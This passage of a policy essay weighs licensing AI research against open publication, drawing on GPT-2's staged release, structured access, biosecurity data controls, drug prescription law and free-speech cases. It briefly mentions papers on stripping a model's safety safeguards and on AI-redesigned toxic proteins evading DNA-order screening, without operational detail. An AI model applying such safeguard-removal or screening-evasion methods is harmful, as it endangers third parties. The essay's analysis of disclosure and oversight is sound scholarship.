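### Who ends up with the capability

There is also a political argument for openness, which Howard (2023) made in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in response to a proposal to license the most advanced models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen is. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore have to limit the public to a restricted service. Staff at the company that built the model will still be able to study the full version, modify it and use it to build the next one, so their lead over the public will grow.

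If a few organisations control a powerful model, Howard expects everyone else who wants power to try to steal it, pay to train their own, or get into those organisations. He writes that the licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He would rather regulate risky uses of AI, hold people liable for the harm they do with it, and make them disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure.

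In 2025 the chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, made a similar complaint about restrictions on research, warning that new publication rules at Google DeepMind would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). In June 2026 the US banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which made Howard's worry about models more concrete. A hospital in Berlin that depended on Fable 5 would have lost access because of a decision by a government its patients can't vote for.

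Publishing papers does less to spread power than releasing models. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, at around $100 million. With the postdoc's method, a similar run might cost $33 million, which more organisations could afford. But the largest companies would get the same discount, and they would still have far more chips than anyone else. Publishing her method stops it from becoming one company's private advantage but doesn't remove the advantages that company already has.

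Openness also gives AI capabilities to people who want to do harm. Howard replies that most people aren't "Bad Guys" and will use AI to create and protect. How much this helps depends on how easy defence is compared with attack. A large number of well-meaning people with good tools can protect against ordinary hacking by finding and repairing flaws, but they may not be able to protect against a virus with no treatment, because a single attacker needs to succeed only once.

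Howard also assumed that society could wait and learn. "We have time", he wrote, citing an estimate that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That was a bold assumption in 2023, and the acceleration of AI research since then has made it much harder to rely on. His argument about power doesn't depend on this assumption, though, because who controls AI matters even more if it becomes very powerful soon.

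### What laboratories already keep back

Leading companies started to publish less before any government told them to. On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on releasing research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer research now.

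The scientists described commercial motives. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they said that the company had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers never came out. All these articles rely on the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another. DeepMind still publishes research, including a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues for how automated scientists might share resources, but that proposal gives competitors little help in building a rival to Gemini, Google's main family of models.

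Safety information has also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model and how its developer tested it. On 9 April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) called this an apparent violation of promises to governments and suggested that competition between companies might be one cause. By late August, British lawmakers were accusing the company of a breach of trust over the delay (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

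Companies give safety as a reason for withholding work, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did in its 2023 statement on capabilities research. But outsiders can't easily check a company's motive, since withholding a result for safety also keeps it from competitors.

Much of the most important AI research is already kept secret, which weakens the case for openness in two ways. First, opponents of licensing can't claim to be defending a system in which everyone shares their results. Second, a six-month embargo on publication makes commercial sense for DeepMind only if it expects that at least some rivals won't find the same results on their own in that time. That counts against the claim that withholding research is futile because others will soon discover it anyway.

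But DeepMind's reported conduct also supports Milton's warning about licensers. The company's reviewers reportedly held back unflattering comparisons between chatbots, which endanger nobody and would help people choose between them. A state office would also have its own interests, though they would differ from a company's.

A licensing requirement would add little to the secrecy of work that companies already hide. It would restrict university researchers more, and their papers are a large part of what people outside the companies can still read and check. This makes licensing university research harder to justify. However, leaving these researchers free to publish would not make the companies more open. To achieve that, governments would have to require companies to disclose information they would rather keep private, such as safety test results.

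## The case for restricting files and users but not papers

As a middle position, a government or company could let researchers publish their findings but control the artefacts that turn those findings into working capabilities, such as a model's weights, a gene sequence or a program that attacks servers. Anyone who wanted an artefact would have to show who they are or accept limits on how they use it.

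### Information and tools

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes one way to restrict files and users. The developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what users do and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane explains that a model is both information and a tool. It is a file of numbers that people can copy and send, and on the right computer it can write a poem or sort job applicants. AI researchers have usually shared models as information, because they want colleagues to be able to check their results and no description of a model is as complete as the model itself.

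Information can often be shared selectively, as when a police sniffer dog shows whether a bag contains drugs without revealing what else is in it. A model can't be shared this way because it has no separate harmful part that its developer could leave out. Microsoft tried to limit the harm from DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text, by publishing the model without the code that retrieves its answers. Without that code, users couldn't get even harmless text, but anyone who found a substitute online could get the offensive text too.

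OpenAI kept the weights of its next large model, GPT-3, on its own computers, and customers sent in queries. Developers had to submit their plans before launching an application, and OpenAI could see what kinds of text people were producing. If an application turned out to be harmful, the company could change the rules or close the account.

A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can limit how much each customer uses the model, log that use and cut off access, much as a pharmacy controls opioids. Its control is tighter than the pharmacy's in one respect, because pills leave with the patient and the weights stay on the servers. A researcher who publishes a method in a paper can't limit its use, know who is using it or take it back from a reader who turns out to be a criminal. Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles after finding that it had no right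 to sell them, but it could do so only because it controlled the software on the devices.

Hosting protects a model only while the file containing its weights stays secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Someone who steals the weights also gets the model without the provider's safety filters. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, counts such filters as part of the system built around a model, along with things like the user interface.

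### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

The staged release of GPT-2 is a fair test of the middle position, because OpenAI published the paper and held back the model file. After OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the digital-rights group EFF noted that the company had also withheld the training code and full dataset, and criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

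OpenAI released four versions of the model over nine months, while other groups published similar models. Models with more parameters (learned numbers) tended to write more coherent text.

| 2019 | What became available |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI's 355-million version; smaller versions of Grover, with training code |
| August | OpenAI's 774-million version; the Brown University students' copy of the full 1.5-billion model |
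| September | Salesforce's CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters; the largest Grover |
| November | OpenAI's own 1.5-billion version |

Outsiders could download a rough equivalent of the full model about eleven weeks before OpenAI released it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2*, the post announcing the Brown copy, that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. Shevlane puts the cost of the computing at $25,000 to $50,000. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth, but they told him that most of it was wasted and that a patient person could have made the copy for under $10,000. Google gave them the computing free, apparently because it wanted researchers to use its chips rather than Nvidia's.

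Google also gave free computing to Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, who announced in June that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release his copy unless someone changed his mind. His copy turned out to be much worse than the original. OpenAI's head of policy called him and described how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing it. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told him that GPT-2 itself wasn't very dangerous, but that a habit of caution would matter when later models were dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his copy private.

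Several companies also limited what they released. Hugging Face and AI21 waited for OpenAI, though AI21 thought the risk was overstated, and Nvidia published its training code without the weights. OpenAI said in August that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet released a full-sized copy. The groups cooperated more than critics of the plan had predicted but, as with the unilateralist's curse, the first group to release a copy mattered more than how many others waited.

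Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success and estimates that it delayed malicious users by about four to seven months. It is harder to say what OpenAI and others gained from the delay. OpenAI signed agreements with four universities to study the unreleased versions. Researchers at one of them, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. The company found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2.

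That could mean the delay worked, or that there was little danger to begin with. OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says the company monitored public forums, where people discussed using GPT-2 for spam but showed little skill. States and sophisticated criminals don't plan operations on public forums, so the monitoring would probably have missed them. The report also acknowledges that once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version, withholding the larger versions could no longer keep motivated groups from obtaining them.

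### Leaving the dangerous part out of a paper

Biologists have used the same approach with data. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health published papers describing a botulinum toxin from a sick infant but left out its gene sequence, which stayed secret until 2015. Further tests showed that the supposedly new toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin could neutralize it.

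The restriction worked well partly because everyone could agree on what would make the sequence safe to publish, and a laboratory could test for it. No comparable test would show that the postdoc's training method had become safe. The case also supports the argument for outside checking, because the fear that justified the secrecy was mistaken and scientists needed access to the toxin to find that out.

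In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers published a paper in *Science* about companies that make DNA to order. These companies use software to compare orders with the sequences of known toxins and viruses. The team used AI design tools to rewrite 72 dangerous proteins, producing tens of thousands of versions with different sequences that might still work. Some of the screening programs missed many of them. Before publishing, the team worked with the programs' makers on a patch, and the patched programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The team didn't make any of the proteins, so the paper doesn't establish how many would have been toxic.

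The paper describes the weakness and the patch, but anyone who wants the sensitive data has to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and biosecurity experts review the request. The material is tiered by how dangerous it could be, from summaries through sensitive technical data to the software that generated the sequences. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. IBBIS can make material public later if the danger passes, and there is a plan for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

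In Shevlane's terms, IBBIS still gives out information. An approved researcher receives a copy and can forward it even after signing a promise not to. A peroxide licence has the same weakness, since the buyer takes the bottle home, but the bottle holds a limited amount.

### Checking users in 2026

AI companies have more control over people who use their models through a service, and in 2026 they began giving some users more access than others. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Many security tasks look the same whether the person asking wants to fix a flaw or exploit it, so a cautious model refuses honest users too. Under the programme, individuals can verify their identity to get fewer refusals, businesses can apply for whole teams, and researchers who need the most permissive models can ask to join an invitation-only group. All of them must still follow rules against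 actions such as stealing data and testing systems without permission.

Anthropic is stricter with Mythos, which it offers only to partners. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research that it offered to qualified business customers in the United States.

These programmes are fairly similar to the European rules on peroxide, since both let people with a good reason get a stronger product than everyone else. Under such a system, the postdoc could publish her training method, and a company that used the method to build a better model would decide who could use the model's riskiest abilities. It is too early to know how well the checks work. A company can see what a verified customer asks, but not always what the customer does with the answer, and an employee of an approved business may share a password or sell what the model finds.

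### A ladder with a public log

Most of these arrangements leave the decision to whoever holds the material, with no set procedure. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes one for research on AI safety. It has four levels of disclosure:

- **Public:** the researcher releases the code, data, tests and results, as far as the law allows.
- **Public with redactions:** the researcher removes items such as weights or the details of an attack, and records why.
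- **Controlled access:** vetted outsiders can see the sensitive material in order to repeat the work or look for flaws.
- **Delayed release:** the researcher announces at once that something is being withheld and why, and publishes it when the risk has fallen.

A committee would decide on each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert in the subject. The members would have to write down who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and how harmful the misuse would be, whether redaction or controlled access would help, which level of restriction they chose, and when they would reconsider it. They would sign an entry in a public log giving the level, the kinds of material withheld, and the review date. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would have to be new.

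Under Navaie's default, a researcher needs permission to withhold research, whereas under a licensing system the postdoc would need permission to publish it. If the committee leaves out any of the five written points, that counts against the restriction. The default favours publication because other people rely on safety research. If a company claims that its model can't help build a weapon, outsiders need to see the evidence, and the company shouldn't be able to hide bad results by calling them dangerous.

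The ladder would suit the paper on removing a model's safeguards, discussed in the case for licensing. The author could publish how often the safeguards fail and give the working instructions only to vetted testers. The ladder suits the postdoc less well. Other researchers would need to see her method to check her claim, but the same method would let them train stronger models, so there is nothing useful to redact.

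Rivals would learn from an entry in the public log that a technique was worth hiding, which is the kind of hint that Conjecture's rules forbid. The committee's rules also have an awkward exception that lets a company's own safety team replace the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is confidential, although a named outsider must still review claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Navaie tested a related scoring system on only eight papers and found good agreement about the scores, but the test doesn't show how a committee would behave with a company's profits at stake.

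### What readers can rebuild from a paper

Restricting files and users but not papers helps only if it is hard to rebuild a model from its paper. Rebuilding one takes code, data and computing power, which students were able to get for GPT-2. GPT-3 was much more expensive to reproduce, but several Chinese groups still built similar models after OpenAI published its paper.

Critics worried about very powerful AI thought the most dangerous thing to come out of GPT-3 was the idea that models get predictably better as developers add data and computing power. OpenAI published that idea too, though Shevlane reports that staff took the concern seriously enough to delay the papers. Leahy, who later co-founded Conjecture, told him that 99.9% of the damage was done when the GPT-3 paper appeared. That number is a guess. OpenAI could control the model in detail but could not control the idea, and Shevlane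 accepts that people could compare the company to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

The cost of rebuilding a model also falls over time. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how anyone could, by 2024, train a model equivalent to the smallest GPT-2 at that price. The postdoc's paper would speed up this fall, because her method would also make it cheaper to rebuild a company's restricted model from published work. A rule that controls weights but not papers would therefore let researchers publish results that make the rule easier to evade.

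How much this matters depends on whom the restriction is meant to stop. A fraudster or a lone terrorist can't spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run, so keeping the weights private works against them, at least for a few years. It does very little against a state or a large company, which might prefer to train its own model anyway. The middle position is therefore a much better answer to crime than to the fear that many developers will build dangerously powerful AI.

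### Who gets in, and who decides

Any check on users favors people at well-known institutions. Grover's lead author gave the largest model to researchers who emailed him. He told Shevlane that he searched for the sender's name online, and that a university address might help. This is very weak security, since a criminal can borrow a name, and it disadvantages honest amateurs and researchers with no web presence. IBBIS checks applicants more carefully, but it also asks for an affiliation. Even a fairly accurate check will turn away many honest people if dishonest applicants are rare.

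The postdoc would probably pass today, but she might not if her contract ended in the spring, even though she would know just as much.

Another question is whether companies should be setting these restrictions at all. OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 treated medical diagnosis as a risky use, which is easy to understand, but they did the same for sorting tweets by political sentiment and writing articles to rank well in search engines. These rules may be sensible for a business, but they also limit what the public may do with an important technology, and no legislature made them. OpenAI says that its approach has let it measure and reduce harm better than a hands-off one would. That is plausible because OpenAI could see how people used the model, but outsiders can't easily check the claim without the same access.

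A company can also use its power over access to protect itself. Shevlane thinks internal review helped large companies hold back risky models in 2019. In 2020, Google's internal reviewers asked the researcher Timnit Gebru not to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many people suspected that the company disliked the subject. People who study a hosted model face a similar problem, because the company can close their accounts if they criticise it.

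*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors can report unflattering findings without fear of losing it. IBBIS, which has no product to protect, already decides who can get the protein data. This would be harder to arrange for a commercial model, because the company would still own the computers and the weights, and no voluntary scheme would give the board the legal power to make it serve a critic or a competitor.

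## Reliable appropriateness or correct information: what a licence secures

Advocates of licensing and advocates of open publication want to protect different things, and American drug law has tried to protect both. In 1938, Congress required every medicine to carry a label telling the buyer how to use it safely, but the law did not mention prescriptions. The FDA soon ruled that some drugs were too dangerous for any label to be adequate, and that pharmacies could sell these only to people with a doctor's prescription. In *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?* (1987), the economist Sam Peltzman complains that officials restricted consumers' choices with a law meant to inform them.

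A good label gives buyers access to correct information, meaning true, checkable facts they can use to decide for themselves what to do. A prescription is meant to provide reliable appropriateness, or assurance that the drug reaches only people and uses for which it is suitable.

A patient can have correct information without reliably appropriate treatment, or the reverse. The leaflet for isotretinoin, a strong acne drug, warns that it causes severe birth defects. The warning is true, but it won't protect a woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant. A doctor who orders a pregnancy test will find out and refuse to prescribe the drug. The leaflet remains true, and she can still read it, look up the studies behind it and judge whether the doctor was right.

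With medicines, a government can provide both goods by giving everyone the leaflet and restricting who can get the pills. A research paper has no separate product to restrict, so the state can keep the postdoc's paper from unsuitable readers only by withholding correct information. Any suitable reader it turns away by mistake loses that information too.

### The argument over prescriptions

Buyers can't see some of the risks of a drug. A man with high blood pressure may not know that his kidneys are weak and that certain blood pressure drugs could damage them further. Someone also has to work out whether a patient has the disease the drug treats. Some drugs also endanger people who don't take them. Careless use of antibiotics, for example, breeds resistant bacteria that then infect others. A label can list all these risks, but after reading it the man still won't know that his kidneys are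 weak, and a selfish buyer will still have no reason to protect other people.

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan thinks adults should be free to buy medicines without a prescription. She compares two patients with diabetes. Debbie's doctor recommends insulin, but she would rather try diet and exercise. Danny's doctor recommends diet and exercise, but he would rather take insulin. Both are ignoring medical advice about their own bodies, yet the law protects Debbie's choice and forbids Danny's.

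One reply is that a right to refuse something doesn't normally include a right to have it. People may decline to join a club that would never admit them. Flanigan accepts this, so she asks why doctors need a patient's informed consent, and argues that each of the usual reasons also supports Danny. Requiring consent is supposed to improve health overall, partly because patients trust doctors who don't coerce or deceive them. Patients also know better than their doctors how a treatment fits into the rest of their lives. Above all, in her view, people have authority over their own bodies even when they choose badly.

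She uses Adderall, a drug for attention deficit disorder, to illustrate the point about patients' lives. A student with urgent work might gain more from it than a rich man who has the disorder but nothing he needs to finish, yet only the rich man can get a prescription.

Under Flanigan's proposal, pharmacies would sell every drug either openly or after offering a conversation with a pharmacist or doctor, which the buyer could decline. Regulators could still certify drugs as safe and effective. Companies that sold contaminated drugs or hid known risks would still be committing a crime. The state would therefore ensure that buyers could get correct information, but leave them to judge whether a drug was appropriate.

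Critics answer that anyone who puts freedom from coercion above everything else would also have to reject seat belt laws and the rules that protect people in medical experiments. Another objection is that respect for autonomy is the weakest reason for informed consent, and that it depends on the claim that consent makes patients better off. If that's right, much of Flanigan's case depends on whether prescription rules improve people's health.

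### Whether prescription rules make people healthier

Peltzman became interested in this question on a trip to Santiago, Chile, where pharmacies advertised American prescription drugs in their windows as sale items. Chile had a prescription law but didn't enforce it. He then compared nine middle-income places that enforced such laws in the 1970s, including Argentina, Spain and Japan, with thirteen that didn't, including Chile, Mexico and Thailand.

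The countries that enforced prescriptions had only a quarter as many deaths from infectious disease as those that didn't. But they were also richer, and once Peltzman had adjusted for income and a few other factors, he found no statistically significant difference. The two groups had about the same rate of deaths from poisoning, although the richer group should have had a lower one. He estimated that enforcing prescriptions raised poisoning deaths by 50% to 100%.

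Peltzman's explanation is that many people who treat themselves are cautious and choose weak drugs, and that if the law sends them to a doctor, they get something stronger. This fits his finding that enforcement raised consumption of prescription-type drugs by more than half. A doctor's advice makes a strong drug safer, but not necessarily safer than the weak drug the patient would have bought alone. The American opioid epidemic, which grew out of prescribed painkillers, also fits, though it doesn't show what would have happened if anyone could have bought them without a prescription.

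American history offers little support for prescription rules. The rate of accidental poisoning fell by about two-thirds in the four decades before the rule was introduced in 1938. It began to climb within a decade of the rule, and by the mid-1970s it had more than doubled. Peltzman attributes the rise mainly to the many powerful new drugs that appeared after the Second World War, so it doesn't show that the rule was harmful.

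Peltzman calls his international evidence crude and tentative, with good reason. He had only 22 places to compare. Governments that enforce drug laws may also be better at recording poisonings, which would make enforcement look deadlier than it was. And he could count only deaths, so he would have missed patients who were harmed by the wrong drug but survived.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. The economic historian Peter Temin found that the benefits of moving drugs from prescription to open sale greatly outweighed the costs. But regulators choose fairly safe drugs for this, so his finding is weak evidence about dangerous ones. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, studied a different control, FDA approval, and argued that its costs include what people take while they wait, such as unapproved treatments that may be unsafe or useless. Nobody has shown clearly that prescription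 rules save patients' lives, so advocates of licensing AI research shouldn't treat the control of medicines as a proven model.

### When the victims are other people

Most of the argument over prescriptions concerns people who might harm themselves, as Danny would if he took insulin he didn't need. A licence for the postdoc's paper, like one for explosives, would protect third parties, who haven't agreed to take any risk.

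This removes a large part of the case on each side. Flanigan's appeal to authority over one's own body can't justify a right to read instructions for attacking someone else. She accepts this kind of limit herself, since she would let the state restrict antibiotics if free sale bred contagious superbugs. Advocates of licensing can't appeal to the doctor's duty to the patient, because a reader of the paper doesn't need protecting from it. They can rely only on harm to others, and Peltzman's figures measure little of that. His data ended in 1980, and antibiotic resistance builds up over decades and crosses borders, so comparing deaths between countries wouldn't reveal much of it.

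An accurate leaflet makes a drug safer, because a patient who reads the wrong dose may die, whereas accurate instructions for removing an AI model's safeguards make misuse easier.

Flanigan's remedy, certification, would therefore backfire for a paper like that. Suppose a hundred papers claimed to show how to strip the safeguards from a popular model, and only five of the methods worked. An official mark on those five would save an attacker from testing the other ninety-five. Ordinary peer review and replication can unintentionally have the same effect.

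The postdoc's paper is a harder case. A hospital and a criminal both need her method to work, so accuracy makes the paper both more useful and more dangerous. To keep the benefit and reduce the danger, a government would have to decide who may read it, much as a doctor decides which patients should take a drug.

### Whether a publication can have a prescriber

A doctor can judge whether a drug is appropriate because she knows the patient. She can ask questions, order tests, prescribe a month's supply and reconsider at the next appointment. A preprint server does none of this for its readers. Peer reviewers don't either, because they judge whether a paper is correct, not who should read it.

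American law has distinguished between advising a client and publishing to strangers. Christopher Lowe, the publisher in the Supreme Court case *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), had been convicted of taking a client's money and tampering with evidence to cover up a fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cancelled his registration as an investment adviser, which he needed to advise clients. He kept selling investment newsletters, and the SEC asked the courts to stop him.

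All eight justices who took part sided with Lowe, but for different reasons. The majority avoided the constitutional question by interpreting the law on investment advisers. It held that Congress had exempted genuine newspapers and financial publications, including regular newsletters that gave every subscriber the same advice. Justice Byron White, whose opinion Chief Justice Burger and Justice Rehnquist joined, objected that this stretched the exemption too far. He thought the law covered Lowe's newsletters, but that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, didn't allow the government to ban Lowe from publishing them.

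White reasoned that someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgement for that specific client is practising a profession, which the state may license. Someone who has no such relationship and writes for any subscriber is publishing. Requiring that person to hold a licence restricts speech, and the government has to justify it as a speech restriction.

White knew that newsletters could do harm, for example by "scalping", in which an adviser buys a share, recommends it to subscribers and sells when their purchases push up the price. Scalping works best for a newsletter with many readers. White wanted publishers to remain subject to the law so that the SEC could punish fraud and make them disclose such trades. His approach would give subscribers correct information and let them decide whether an investment suited them.

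The postdoc is publishing by White's test, because she doesn't know her readers or exercise judgement for any of them. *Lowe* therefore shows why the state can't simply treat authors as it treats doctors. But a bad share tip mainly hurts the subscriber who follows it, whereas her paper might hurt people who never read it. *Lowe* doesn't rule out restricting a dangerous publication, which is a separate question about prior restraint.

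The Supreme Court has since narrowed the state's power over professionals who do know their clients. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged Colorado's ban on therapy meant to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had upheld the ban as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. But *The First Amendment in Therapy*, in the Syracuse Law Review, explains that Chiles only talked with her clients and prescribed no drugs or physical treatment.

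On 31 March the justices ruled 8–1 that Colorado discriminated against her point of view when it applied the ban to her. They sent the case back for strict scrutiny, SCOTUSblog reports. Under that test, the state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Justice Neil Gorsuch repeated the Court's earlier position that speech doesn't lose protection just because the speaker is a professional, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rules against Colorado in First Amendment dispute*.

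Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that this reasoning threatens many licensing and malpractice rules (the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *The Counselor Will See You Now* summarises her opinion). A critic in SCOTUSblog asks whether a state could still forbid therapists from advising a patient to commit suicide, and notes that the majority pointed to malpractice suits as the remedy for harmful advice. Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that it will make other laws on medical practice harder to defend. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, which is hostile to the ruling, notes that Gorsuch claimed to limit it to treatments that consist only of speech.

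A licence for AI papers wouldn't obviously favour one opinion over another, so *Chiles* doesn't decide the postdoc's case. But it makes it much harder for a government to argue that it may license researchers' papers as it licenses counsellors, on the grounds that researchers are professionals and professional speech gets less protection. Malpractice suits would be a poor substitute for licensing, because while a patient can sue her therapist, a fraud victim would struggle to show that the fraud depended on one paper about efficient training.

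If authors can't act as prescribers, someone else could check the readers. Evans and colleagues favour this for the most dangerous biology, but they also quote a 2016 report in which the US biosecurity advisory board described attempts to build a system for sharing unclassified research only with those who need it as "to date unsuccessful". IBBIS now screens people who want the sensitive protein data, which is a serious attempt at such a system, though for a small and specialised group of readers.

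### What a check on readers would do

Suppose 100,000 people want to read a restricted paper, and 10 of them are malicious. A licensing office runs a check that stops 90% of the malicious readers and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else. These rates are generous, since malicious applicants will lie.

The check stops 9 of the 10 malicious readers. It also turns away about 5,000 legitimate readers (5% of the other 99,990), so only about one refusal in 557 is correct.

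The same check would work much better in medicine, where unsuitable patients are common. If 20,000 of 100,000 patients shouldn't take a drug, a doctor with the same error rates would correctly refuse 18,000 and wrongly refuse 4,000, so more than four in five refusals would be right. Most of the difference in usefulness between the doctor and the office comes from how many unsuitable people apply. The office would have to refuse fewer than one legitimate reader in 11,000 to make no more wrong refusals than right ones.

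The check could still be worthwhile. If each malicious reader would do separate harm, stopping one must prevent more than about 555 times the loss from refusing one legitimate reader. Instructions for making a deadly virus easily meet that condition. Most of the 5,000 legitimate readers refused would lose little more than some interesting reading, and the office could let those with a real need appeal.

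The calculation changes if one malicious reader is enough to cause the harm, for instance by passing the paper to the others. On average one gets through, but sometimes none does. If the office's errors are independent, the check lowers the chance of harm from near certainty to about 65%, the same figure as for the ten research groups in the unilateralist's curse, while still refusing 5,000 legitimate readers. The check is then worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 14,000 times as bad as one wrong refusal. A pandemic would still be that bad. The harm from the postdoc's paper probably wouldn't be, unless one believes that a single efficiency gain in the wrong hands could lead to a catastrophe. The refused readers would include engineers at hospitals and universities who had a practical use for her method. A company with ten thousand chips would have no trouble getting an employee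 approved.

### What drug approval takes for granted

A licensing office could instead examine the paper and ignore its readers, as the FDA examines a drug before anyone may sell it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. They find that advanced AI models poorly meet the conditions on which this system relies. Research papers meet those conditions even less well than the models do.

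| Condition | A new drug | A research paper |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | One molecule, the same for every patient | An idea that may also fit in a forum comment |
| A known firm | A company that wants to sell the drug | Anyone, including people outside any institution |
| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage | Whatever its readers decide to do |
| Visible tests | Trials in clinics that the regulator knows about | Experiments on the author's own computer |
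| Visible release | Insurers pay only for recognised treatments | Public from the moment it appears |
| Professionals who control use | Doctors and pharmacists | None |

Nobody can publish a paper secretly and still reach the public, so a licensing office can discover an illegal one. But by then others are already reading it, whereas a drug regulator that discovers an illegal drug can still seize the stock.

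Measuring the risk is the most serious difficulty. Drug companies can give the same molecule to thousands of patients and count how many suffer liver damage, a harm that doctors have studied for decades. Carpenter and Ezell say that AI regulators may not be able to put probabilities on the harms they fear, or even list them all. They compare "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A regulator can at least run tests on a model, but it can't test what readers will do with a paper without letting them read it.

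Drug companies also have a reason to cooperate. Most of their profit comes from new drugs, so a company that deceives the FDA risks delays to the drugs it hopes to sell later. The postdoc may make one discovery like this in her career. She has no future approvals to protect, and she couldn't pay for anything like a clinical trial.

Even the FDA struggles to get follow-up research completed after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed 26 of the 85 studies they had promised. If new evidence turns up, the agency can still change a drug's label or withdraw the drug, but an office that licensed papers would have to make the right decision at the start, when it had the least information.

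Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI models. The American system for approving drugs took most of a century to develop. In 1906 the federal government could only remove bad drugs already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Better tests and a small number of large developers could make AI models easier to regulate over time. Papers wouldn't become easier to regulate, because anyone with a good idea can write one and better tests of models won't reveal what a reader intends.

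Drug approval also produces new information, which a licence for papers would not. The regulator demands more evidence than a company would gather for itself, and much of what is learned ends up on the label. Doctors, and patients who distrust their doctors, can then use it to decide whether the drug is appropriate. If an office refused the postdoc's paper, it would have no trial results to publish, and it couldn't fully explain its decision without giving away the method.

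## How drug and explosives law treats instructions

American law licenses drugs and explosives but mostly doesn't license the knowledge of how to make them, and British law comes close to doing so only indirectly. Someone who wants to license AI papers the way governments license dangerous goods assumes that a country which licenses the goods also licenses that knowledge. Scanlon had a similar idea, that most people would accept a law against spreading instructions for making weapons.

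### Shulgin's books and his licence

The Californian chemist Alexander Shulgin made and tested more than 200 psychedelic and related compounds. For years he held a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) licence to work with illegal drugs. In 1991 he and his wife Ann published *PiHKAL*, a book that included recipes for ecstasy and many other drugs. It sold more than 21,000 copies, according to The Independent, although readers needed a chemistry degree to follow it.

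A DEA representative said the Shulgins' books were pretty much cookbooks for illegal drugs. In 1994 the agency inspected Shulgin's home laboratory, fined him $25,000 and revoked his registration. MuckRock's *The DEA raided "the grandfather of ecstasy" over a "High Times" article* cites reports that an interview about *PiHKAL* in a drug magazine prompted the raid. The official grounds were record-keeping and administrative failings, and MAPS, a group that supports psychedelic research, conceded in its newsletter that the long list of them seemed to justify ending his licence. But MAPS was puzzled that two earlier reviews of the laboratory, both before the book came out, had produced no complaints.

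Shulgin lost his permission to handle the drugs but could still write about how to make them, and he and Ann published a second volume in 1997. According to Scientific American, many of the compounds he had invented or tested became illegal one by one, including some that nobody had ever made. The government did not restrict what had been written about those compounds.

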